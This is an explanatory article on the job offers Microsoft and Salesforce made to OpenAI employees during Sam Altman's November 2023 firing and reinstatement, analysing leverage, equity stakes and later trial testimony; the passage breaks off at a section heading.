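# Microsoft's and Salesforce's job offers to OpenAI staff in November 2023

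## Altman's firing and the staff's threat to leave

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He had the job back by the following Tuesday night. While he was out, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised a job to any who wanted one. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, also publicly offered jobs to OpenAI's researchers.

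The usual interpretation is that the staff brought Altman back by threatening to quit, and that the job offers made the threat credible. Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Emails, text messages and testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, public since 2026, show much more about what Microsoft had planned and how the directors reasoned.

### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. The nonprofit kept control through a management company it owned. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, the nonprofit's board controlled every entity in the group,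 including the one in which Microsoft held a minority stake. That entity's operating agreement contained a warning that investors would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI's investors and employees could not vote the directors out, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. After the firing the board had four members: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All but Sutskever were independent directors. These three held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out in its announcement of the firing, so they had no financial stake to lose if the company collapsed.

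Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit, counts $1 billion in 2019 and more than $12 billion in later rounds. The first investment bought Microsoft exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a licence to sell its technology, and an effective veto over mergers, changes to the company's structure and similar decisions, but not a board seat. The directors fired the chief executive without asking Microsoft, so they evidently did not need its consent.

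### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Mira Murati on Thursday night that they were firing Altman. She was the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. The board told Altman at noon Pacific time and published its announcement. It said it fired him because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job, but it gave no examples.

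Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned by that night. In an email to colleagues that weekend, quoted by GeekWire, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too. Employees therefore seem to have started talking about leaving before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job.

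Altman, Brockman and Microsoft negotiated with the four directors over the weekend but reached no agreement. In case the talks failed, Microsoft planned a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., for Altman and anyone who came with him. By Saturday evening its lawyers had the papers ready and Nadella had texted Altman the plan. On Sunday night, although Altman had returned to OpenAI's headquarters, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive.

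Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group. The Information (2023), a technology news site, posted the story at 12:17 am Pacific time on Monday. Because the announcement came so close to midnight, some accounts date it to Sunday and others to Monday. At 6:49 am the site reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit.

In a post on Monday, 20 November, Benioff asked OpenAI researchers to send him their CVs and offered to match their salaries, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), which carried a Financial Times report. Mustafa Suleyman, founder of the AI start-up Inflection, posted "Come run with us!", and an investor in OpenAI told the paper that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. These rivals were interested in researchers, so OpenAI's accountants and recruiters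 could not count on jobs at Salesforce or Inflection, while Microsoft's promise covered all staff.

The board did not give way on Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the paper that the board was ready to test whether employees would really quit. By then, OpenAI's venture capital investors had sided with the staff and were looking into legal action. Nadella said in broadcast interviews that he would back Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

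On Tuesday 21 November Scott posted publicly that Microsoft would match the pay of OpenAI employees who joined it. The post may have added to the pressure on the board, but it cannot explain the signatures on the letter, because nearly everyone had already signed. Meanwhile, Altman was exchanging text messages with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about who should sit on a new board, and Nadella and Scott objected to some of the names. Late that night OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

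### The employees' letter

In their letter to the board, the staff wrote that the way the directors had fired Altman and removed Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They wanted every current director to resign, Altman and Brockman to return, and two new lead independent directors to be appointed. They suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had earlier sat on OpenAI's board.

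Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the letter, in which the signatories said they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary" if the board refused their demands. They added that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They then said more firmly that they "will take this step imminently" unless the directors met their demands. Employees who signed on Monday had not yet resigned and could still decide to stay.

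The number of signatures grew through Monday, and the published figures differ mostly because reporters counted at different hours:

- Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) had about 500, from a person familiar with the matter.
- Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) cites the journalist Kara Swisher for 505 out of 700, and Bloomberg for more than 700 out of about 770 by Monday afternoon.
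- *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023), a reprint of a WIRED report, gives 738 out of about 770 as of 5:10 pm Eastern time.
- Axios gave 745.
- The Irish Times has the highest count, 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday, from people with direct knowledge.

The late counts of signatures all come to 96 or 97 percent of the company. The Associated Press, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) ran, said it had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

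Murati's and Sutskever's signatures mattered more than the total number. The board had put Murati in charge days earlier. Sutskever had helped to fire Altman and now said publicly that he regretted it. By signing, he was in effect asking for his own removal from the board, and his change of side left three directors holding out. The staff may have had help writing the letter. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft it. Those investors stood to lose their entire investment.

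Tuesday's settlement gave the signatories much of what they had asked for. Altman returned, and three of the four directors left. But D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation, led by Taylor, into the events behind his firing.

### Leverage, outside options and credible threats

Leverage is the power to win a concession because refusing would leave the other side worse off than agreeing. OpenAI's employees had leverage over the directors to the extent that the directors thought losing the staff was worse than taking Altman back. The employees' outside option, meaning what they could do if negotiations failed, was to take a job elsewhere. A threat is credible when the other side believes that those making it would carry it out.

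Outside options, credible threats and leverage are easy to confuse. An engineer with several good offers has an excellent outside option, but her threat to leave is not credible if everyone can see that she would much rather stay. Even a fully credible threat may give her no leverage if her employer is willing to lose her.

In their letter, the employees accused OpenAI's directors of having told the company's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the directors meant this, the threat of losing the staff may have frightened them less than it would an ordinary board. But if the whole staff moved to Microsoft, the research would continue outside the nonprofit's control. According to California Insider, Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us".

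### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI did not pay its employees in ordinary shares in 2023. It gave them profit participation units, or PPUs, which entitled the holder to a part of the company's future profits. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, sets out the terms, drawing on the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi. An employee received a grant of units at no charge and earned them over four years, a quarter each year. OpenAI valued them at the price investors had most recently paid for employees' units. If the company never made a profit and the holder never found a buyer, they were worth nothing. (The arrangement is now history: since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's *Our structure* states, all equity holders own the same type of traditional stock.)

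OpenAI was far from profitable, so the practical way to turn PPUs into money was a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy employees' holdings. The Information reported that one such sale, earlier in 2023, implied a value of about $27 billion for the company, which then had about 400 employees. Close to half of the people who could sign the letter in November had therefore joined after that sale.

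When the board fired Altman, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had almost completed a deal to buy up to $1 billion of holdings in OpenAI, and possibly more. The deal valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times the earlier valuation. Spread evenly over 770 people, $1 billion would come to about $1.3 million each. This average only illustrates the scale, since other investors could sell too and long-serving employees presumably held far more than new ones.

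The sale's prospects changed with Altman's chances of returning to OpenAI. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night it looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, with both men apparently bound for Microsoft, Shontell judged it "as good as dead" without Altman at OpenAI. After Altman was reinstated, The Information reported that the sale was back on track and should close in December.

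Employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him or the board, so the letter alone is poor evidence of loyalty. Their financial interest also affects how credible the threat was, because leaving would have been expensive. Anyone who resigned would have given up the units they had not yet earned, and their earned units would have been claims on the profits of a company that had just lost its staff. A new employer that matched only their salaries would not have made up most of that loss.

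## What Microsoft and Salesforce offered

PPUs made up most of what an OpenAI employee stood to lose by resigning, so the value of a job offer depended on what the new employer meant by matching pay. Benioff and Scott both promised to match it in short posts on X, but neither explained how. Microsoft had also privately assured the staff of jobs before Scott posted, but as far as the public record shows, that assurance did not mention pay.

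### Salesforce's offer

On Monday 20 November Benioff wrote that Salesforce would match "any OpenAI researcher who has tendered their resignation full cash & equity OTE". Recruits would start immediately on the Einstein Trusted AI research team under Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist. Einstein is the company's brand for the AI in its business software. The team's work included conversational AI, language processing and ways for AI to reduce environmental harm, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). The team was advertising four jobs and two internships when Benioff posted.

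Bloomberg's *Benioff Woos OpenAI Staff to Salesforce With Offer to Match Pay* (2023) reports that Salesforce's offer was limited to researchers who had quit OpenAI. Some headlines, including this one with the word "staff", made the offer sound wider than it was.

Applicants were to email their CVs directly to Benioff, according to the post quoted in Fox Business' *Salesforce moves to recruit unsettled OpenAI workers amid Altman departure*. ITPro's *Salesforce looks to poach outbound OpenAI staff with "full cash" compensation offer* quotes nearly the same text, but without that line.

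He also extended the offer to visa holders in a separate post, naming the O-1 and H-1B. These US work visas tie the holder to a sponsor, so resigning can put the holder's right to stay in the country at risk. Jones took the post to cover any OpenAI employee whose visa status the upheaval might affect, while LatestLY (2023) took it to cover only researchers who had resigned.

In recruitment, OTE stands for on-target earnings. LatestLY wrongly expanded it as "open trade equity", a term from futures trading. On-target earnings are most common in sales jobs and do not normally include shares, so "cash & equity OTE" is loose wording. Benioff presumably meant that Salesforce would match a researcher's whole package, including equity.

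### Microsoft's offers

Microsoft made its promises over about two days. In his midnight announcement, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), which Microsoft dates to 19 November, Nadella wrote only that Altman and Brockman would come "together with colleagues". He did not say how many colleagues or mention their pay.

Microsoft gave the private assurance next, or perhaps at the same time. The public learned of it on Monday from the employees' letter, whose signatories did not name the executive who had given it. Microsoft had not commented on hiring the whole company when Jones wrote that evening. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella later confirmed the substance of the assurance under oath, testifying that he offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other employees who might leave.

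Scott made the promise public on Tuesday in a post addressed to "my partners at OpenAI". He wrote that Microsoft had seen their petition (the letter) and that "if needed, you have a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". The Hill reproduces the post in *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

| | Microsoft's private assurance | Scott's post | Benioff's first post |
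|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By 20 November | 21 November | 20 November |
| Eligible | All OpenAI employees | "My partners at OpenAI" | Researchers who had resigned |
| Promise | A position | A role with matching compensation | Matching cash and equity |
| Condition | Choosing to join | "If needed" | Resigning first |
| Workplace | New subsidiary under Altman and Brockman | Altman's new research lab | Einstein team under Savarese |

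The two offers differed more in their conditions than in their pay. Salesforce's required people to have resigned from OpenAI, and only a handful of researchers had done so on the day Benioff posted it. Anyone else had to quit first and then rely on a social media post. OpenAI's staff could hold Microsoft's offer in reserve while they stayed in their jobs and waited to see what the board did. Scott seems to have used "if needed" to mean "if Altman does not return", which is how The Information later explained the offer.

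Benioff mentioned equity, while Scott wrote only "compensation", which would normally include it. Neither said at what price he would value PPUs. A grant worth $1 million when OpenAI's valuation was $27 billion would be worth about $3.2 million at the $86 billion valuation in the planned tender offer, ignoring dilution, and an employer could have claimed to match it at either figure. Neither man said how long a recruit would have to stay to earn the replacement equity, or whether the offer had a deadline.

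Microsoft and Salesforce had the advantage that their shares trade publicly. Recruits could sell their shares once they had earned them, whereas staff at OpenAI had to wait for the company to arrange another tender offer.

### Microsoft RAI Inc.

Microsoft developed its plan for a subsidiary three days before Scott's post. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella wrote "Call when done" and said he had an idea. At 8:25 that evening, Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer.

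The "RAI" in Microsoft RAI Inc. stood for Responsible Artificial Intelligence. According to GeekWire, Smith wrote in a message that the lawyers could file the papers as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then put money into the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Smith wrote that the company was ready "if that's the direction we need to head", and Altman replied "kk".

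Some later accounts date the subsidiary's creation too early. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report on Nadella's testimony, says Microsoft had established it by the morning after the firing. Smith's message suggests that Microsoft had prepared papers that weekend but had not yet filed them or funded anything. The preparation was still serious, and it began two days before most of the staff signed the letter.

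Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it needed only the staff to carry on OpenAI's work, not the company itself. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, sees the plan as the model for deals that large technology companies later made often, in which the buyer hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without acquiring the company. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024 and put Suleyman in charge of its AI work.

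### The $25 billion estimate

On Monday 20 November, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella an estimate of what the staff's equity would cost. He put it at $25 billion without Sutskever's equity, or $29 billion with the units Sutskever had already earned, according to a report in The Information quoted by Siegler. Even the lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

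GeekWire and The American Bazaar say that Microsoft worked out the estimate, while Gulf News credits one of OpenAI's co-founders. Lightcap is the most likely source, since he wrote the text and was in a position to know who held what. If so, he was helping Microsoft estimate the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff while he was still an OpenAI executive.

It is also unclear which equity the $25 billion covered. GeekWire, citing Nadella's deposition, says it would have matched employees' compensation and *unvested* equity. But *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) and *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) both describe Sutskever's $4 billion as *vested*. Lightcap is unlikely to have added Sutskever's vested units to a total of everyone else's unvested ones, so the $25 billion probably included vested units and may have included unvested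 ones too. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that the sum would match salaries, stock packages and equity expectations, which could cover either kind.

The difference would have mattered to anyone thinking of leaving. Suppose an employee was halfway through earning a grant worth $4 million. If she resigned, she would forfeit $2 million in unvested units and keep $2 million in vested ones, which might soon be worthless if the rest of the staff left too. To compensate her fully, Microsoft would have had to pay for both. If Lightcap had counted only the vested or only the unvested units, the total cost would have been well above $25 billion.

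Siegler compares the estimate with a $29 billion valuation from earlier sales of employees' holdings and infers that Microsoft was treating the staff as if they owned nearly the whole company. This is unlikely, because Siegler himself says Microsoft had a right to 49 percent of the profits. Lightcap more likely used the $86 billion valuation from the tender offer, which would put the staff's share at a more plausible 29 percent, or 34 percent with Sutskever's vested units. Microsoft would then have been paying a price that outside investors had agreed to before the crisis but were unlikely to pay for OpenAI without its staff.

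The estimate included nothing for Altman because he held no PPUs. It also excluded OpenAI's other investors, though Siegler thinks Microsoft would probably have paid them something to avoid being sued.

Nadella confirmed the estimate when he testified in May 2026, and acknowledged that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). So Scott probably meant to include equity when he wrote "compensation", although the staff reading his post had no figure, and some doubted that Microsoft would pay in full.

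Divided among 770 employees, $25 billion averages about $32 million each, but hardly anyone's holding would have been close to that. Sutskever's vested units, which the $25 billion does not include, were worth more than 120 times that average. Gulf News reports that Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion in May 2026, or about 3.5 percent of the company, which was then valued at more than $850 billion. If he had a similar share in 2023, it was worth around $3 billion at the tender offer price. That would be more than a tenth of Lightcap's $25 billion total, if Lightcap counted it.

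New employees, who made up close to half the staff, had far less. The most recent recruits had joined after most or all of the rise in OpenAI's valuation, and those with less than a year at the company would also have earned few or no units. The median holding was probably a small fraction of $32 million, but nobody has published the figure.

### How people reacted

OpenAI researchers publicly rebuffed Benioff. Boris Power, the head of applied research, wrote, "Lol, like it was ever about compensation." He said that more than 95 percent of the staff had signed the letter in under 24 hours, and that pay "never crossed my mind". Tony Wu, a researcher, was more polite. He called the offer "super generous" but said his team was with Altman, Murati and Brockman "to the end".

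Benioff also approached another employee, Steven Heidel, directly. Benzinga reports that he promised Heidel access to Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. Heidel replied that he loved Slack, but "the company that builds tableau isn't going to build AGI". (Tableau is Salesforce's software for making charts.) Business Insider judged that the pitch was attracting more internet trolls than OpenAI employees. One user who claimed to be OpenAI's janitor applied for a job and got over 2,200 likes in ten hours.

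These replies show that at least three people found Salesforce unattractive and were willing to say so under their own names. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the staff. Colleagues were watching, and the campaign to bring Altman back depended on employees staying together, so anyone tempted by Benioff's offer had good reason to email him quietly. Power's remark about pay is also unlikely to describe all 770 employees, given how much money they stood to make from the tender offer.

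Other recruiters were less specific. Jim Fan, a senior AI scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that his team would be interested in OpenAI's engineers, researchers and product staff, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*. People at Meta also advertised openings. Jones found no other company making an offer as bold as Benioff's.

Scott's post annoyed some Microsoft employees. The company had announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023 and made further cuts in July. In May Nadella had told full-time staff that they would get no pay rise that year, and Fortune (2023) reported in August that their bonuses were likely to shrink too. Now Microsoft was promising to match the pay of several hundred outsiders. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023) quotes one employee, who complained to Business Insider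 of having worked even harder after hearing that "there's no budget to hire more people". Another spoke of "different classes of employees". Others owned Microsoft shares and hoped the new unit would raise the price. The complaints came from a few unnamed people, who did not yet know about the $25 billion.

### Whether anyone was hired

Altman and his staff never moved to Microsoft, although people still say they did. The mistake began with the first day's coverage. ITPro wrote on 20 November that Altman and Brockman "have since joined Microsoft", and Fortune (2023) called them its "newest employees", although Nadella had written that they "will be joining". That same evening, Jones cautioned that the hire was reportedly not final, because both men were still willing to return to OpenAI if the directors who had removed Altman resigned.

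They went back to OpenAI on Tuesday night, hours after Scott's post, and Microsoft dropped its plan. The Information states that the hires Scott had promised "never happened".

There is no sign that Salesforce hired anyone either. Benzinga noted at the time that the number of people who had contacted Benioff was undisclosed, and no figure seems to have come out since. Seven weeks later, Robison (2024) recalled the offer in *Salesforce and Slack 'pause all hiring' in tech and product divisions* but mentioned no recruits. Her article was about a leaked memo on a hiring pause, which Salesforce said mischaracterised its plans. A researcher or two could have joined without an announcement, but Benioff had made his pitch publicly and would probably have wanted people to know if it had worked.

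## How the offers affected the board's decision

Neither company hired anyone, so the offers could only have affected the board's decision by changing what the directors expected to happen if they refused to take Altman back. Without Microsoft's offer, more than 700 people would have had to find new jobs one by one. Some would have gone to Google or to Anthropic, a rival AI company, and others would probably have stayed once they saw colleagues staying. The directors could have hoped to keep enough people to run a smaller company.

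Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff together, under Altman and Brockman. It already supplied OpenAI with custom-built supercomputers, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports, and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Employees who moved could expect to join their colleagues and continue much the same work.

The offers made the staff's threat to resign more credible. They also changed what the directors would lose if the staff left, which may have mattered more. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled OpenAI's executives telling the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. As he remembered it, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. A director who believed that would have seen OpenAI's collapse as less of a threat than the same people building the same systems at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

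### What Toner said

In a recorded deposition, which the court heard in May 2026, Toner said Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and all the other employees "changed the calculus for us" about the best way "to pursue the nonprofit mission", according to Luciano-Adams. She said Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together. It also gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement", she said, since the company might otherwise fall apart.

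Toner's account is the most direct evidence that the offer influenced the board, because she was one of the four people who made the decision. It also fits the timing of the directors' actions, since they chose Shear over Altman on Sunday night, before Nadella had announced anything, and took Altman back two days later.

Luciano-Adams seems to be the only reporter who printed these remarks, so we have only one source for their exact wording. Field and Lopatto (2026) covered the same deposition in The Verge's live blog but wrote about other parts of it. Toner was also speaking after she had lost the dispute, and a former director might find it easier to point to Microsoft than to admit misjudging the staff. Sutskever, at least, had misjudged them. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board also had not asked Microsoft or any other investor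 for its views before firing Altman, according to Field and Lopatto's summary of Toner's evidence.

Toner said "us", but it is unclear how far she could speak for the other directors. Sutskever had changed sides by Monday, so if the board decided by ordinary majority, Altman needed the support of two of the remaining three directors. Field and Lopatto's posts on McCauley's testimony are about what she called "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit", not about Microsoft.

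The directors also had few alternatives left. Over the weekend they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought this "worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever told the court he was "not excited" about a merger, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, but said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

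A merger with Anthropic would have given the board its own alternative, letting the research continue without Altman. By Monday that option was apparently gone, and it would have been hard to revive because employees who did not want to work for Amodei could now work for Altman at Microsoft. That left the directors with Shear and whichever employees chose to stay.

### Sutskever's and Murati's fear of collapse

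Sutskever gave the court a simpler reason for changing sides. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, in words quoted by the Observer. He called his reversal a "Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate long pass. (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* attaches the phrase to the firing, but the Observer and Piedmont Exedra both attach it to Altman's return, which makes more sense.)

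His testimony is better evidence for the staff's leverage than for Microsoft's. According to Piedmont Exedra, he feared the instability that the firing had caused. Reuters reports that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. He presumably knew by Monday, since the letter he signed cited Microsoft's assurance of jobs. But he could have had the same fear without Microsoft's offer, because OpenAI would have collapsed just as surely if its employees had scattered to a dozen companies. He also testified that he had not worried about losing his equity. That is hard to check, and on his lawyer's instructions he did not say what the equity was worth.

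Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had worried about it "completely blowing up" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She also said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to explain themselves more fully. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that she tried to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles while she was interim chief executive.

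The directors therefore heard from their own appointee over the weekend that they had made a serious mistake, and they responded by replacing her with Shear. If she warned them then of the collapse she later described in court, the warning alone did not change their decision.

### The order of events

By Monday the directors had both Microsoft's offer and a letter signed by nearly all OpenAI staff, including Sutskever. The two arrived within hours of each other, and the signatories used the offer to support their threat to leave. The dates do not show how many people would have signed without the offer, or whether the directors would have ignored a letter that named no new employer.

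Even so, the directors held out through Monday. The delay does not mean the offer had no effect on them, because they and Altman still had to agree on who would govern OpenAI. By holding out, they secured D'Angelo's seat and the investigation, and kept Altman off the board, which he rejoined in 2024.

Scott's public post on Tuesday probably mattered less than the private assurance, because Altman and the board were already moving towards a settlement. That morning Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish", according to GeekWire. Later he called the prospects for a five-member board "reasonably positive" and said Shear was talking to the remaining directors.

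The published times do not show whether Scott posted before or after the directors agreed in principle. Altman's message thanking the Microsoft executives seems to have followed the outline of a three-person board, but GeekWire puts the message at 2:38 pm and the outline in the evening.

Scott's post could still have made Microsoft's offer more credible to the directors. As far as the public record shows, they knew about the assurance of jobs for everyone from the employees' letter, and people bargaining for a concession have good reason to exaggerate their other offers. In the post, a Microsoft executive made the promise directly and included matching pay, so Microsoft would have found it embarrassing to back out. The post may also have reassured employees who were having second thoughts about what they had signed. But no director seems to have mentioned it in testimony, and Microsoft had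 already made the offer Toner described, to hire everyone, by Monday.

### Whether Benioff's offer mattered

No published testimony or document seems to tie Salesforce's offer to the board's decision. Toner spoke only of Microsoft in her reported remarks, and GeekWire's account of the messages between Altman and Microsoft's executives does not mention Salesforce. Salesforce's offer would also have worried the directors much less than Microsoft's, because Benioff wanted only researchers who had already resigned, and Salesforce had neither Altman nor a licence to OpenAI's technology. Losing some researchers to Salesforce would have hurt OpenAI, but the company would have survived.

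Benioff could have affected the board's decision indirectly by making Microsoft more eager to hire. Nadella testified that he did not want OpenAI's employees to "get picked off by these recruiters", and Benioff was the most conspicuous recruiter that week. But Microsoft's lawyers had the papers for the subsidiary ready on Saturday, two days before Benioff posted. His offer might have prompted Scott to promise matching pay on Tuesday, but there is no evidence that it did. Bret Taylor's past at Salesforce is not a sign of Benioff's influence, since the staff had proposed Taylor in their letter.

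### Whose leverage it was

Journalists have credited Altman's return both to OpenAI's staff and to Microsoft. In November 2023 Fortune wrote that the board faced "a full mutiny from its employees", and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says Altman returned "after employees protested". Newsday, by contrast, says Microsoft "helped orchestrate" his comeback.

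Toner said the offer strengthened Altman, and there is a good case for this. The staff were threatening to follow him, and Microsoft had designed its subsidiary around him, so he could call off the threat by accepting the board's terms. He also settled for less than the employees had demanded by accepting that D'Angelo would stay on the board. He texted Microsoft's executives about the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

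Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Atkins. He said his motives were to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In his deposition he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave and "go to our competition".

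These motives are believable. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's research, so it would do best if OpenAI survived intact. It could accept the cost of hiring the staff itself, but it would do badly if they went to Google. With the offer in place, Nadella could expect to keep the team whatever the board decided, so he didn't need to demand anything.

He also testified that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". This is harder to believe, because offering every employee another job made it easier for them to leave. He may have meant that they were leaving anyway and that he was trying to calm them. If so, the offer affected where they would go more than whether they would leave.

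Nadella may not have meant to press the directors, but he changed what they could expect if they refused to settle. During the crisis he told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He said at trial that he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI imploded. He wanted to reassure customers, but Microsoft's ability to carry on also gave the directors a reason to settle, because they could not stop the work by letting OpenAI fail.

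Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. One of them, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that a giant for-profit company was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". The evidence for this is mostly the text messages that Altman exchanged with Nadella, Scott and Smith on Tuesday 21 November.

### Microsoft's objections to proposed directors

The court first released those messages with most of the candidates' names blacked out, but a version introduced during Nadella's testimony restored many of them, according to a later GeekWire report. Scott's "strong, strong no" was to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video games executive, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Neither candidate joined the board, and Nadella acknowledged in court that he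 had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors.

Larry Summers joined the board despite Microsoft's reservations. Smith called him "so mercurial" and thought him too risky. Altman asked, "can you guys live with it?", and Nadella asked to speak to Summers. Microsoft's executives also proposed about a dozen other candidates, none of whom sat on the three-person board that took over. One of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, later became a director in March 2024.

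Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both points are fair, but Altman clearly felt he needed Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft would employ him if the talks failed, and OpenAI would need Microsoft's money and computers if they succeeded.

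The messages are therefore good evidence that Microsoft had leverage over Altman, but weaker evidence that it had leverage over the directors, who were not part of the conversation. Altman may have dropped Greene before the directors considered her, or they may have had their own objections to her.

Musk's lawyers also asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". He was therefore looking for a different kind of director from Toner and her colleagues, who had been weighing how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. But his preference alone does not show that Microsoft made them leave.

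### The verdict

The trial of Musk's lawsuit did not settle whose leverage brought Altman back. Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, meaning that it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders misuse his charitable donations. In May 2026 the jury found that he had brought his claims too late.

Jay Jurata, one of Microsoft's lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that to hold the company liable, the jury would have had to find that Musk sued in time, that Microsoft actually knew of a breach, and that it substantially assisted in it. The jurors decided that Musk had sued too late, so they did not need to rule on what Microsoft had done. Even if they had, they could have decided whether Microsoft helped to breach a trust without deciding whether the directors gave way to the staff, to Altman or to Microsoft.

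## Whether the staff would have gone to Microsoft

Altman returned before anyone had to act on the letter, so the directors never found out how many signatories would have left. Within weeks, some employees told a reporter that hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft. They may well have meant it, but people take jobs they don't want when staying looks worse.

### The Business Insider report

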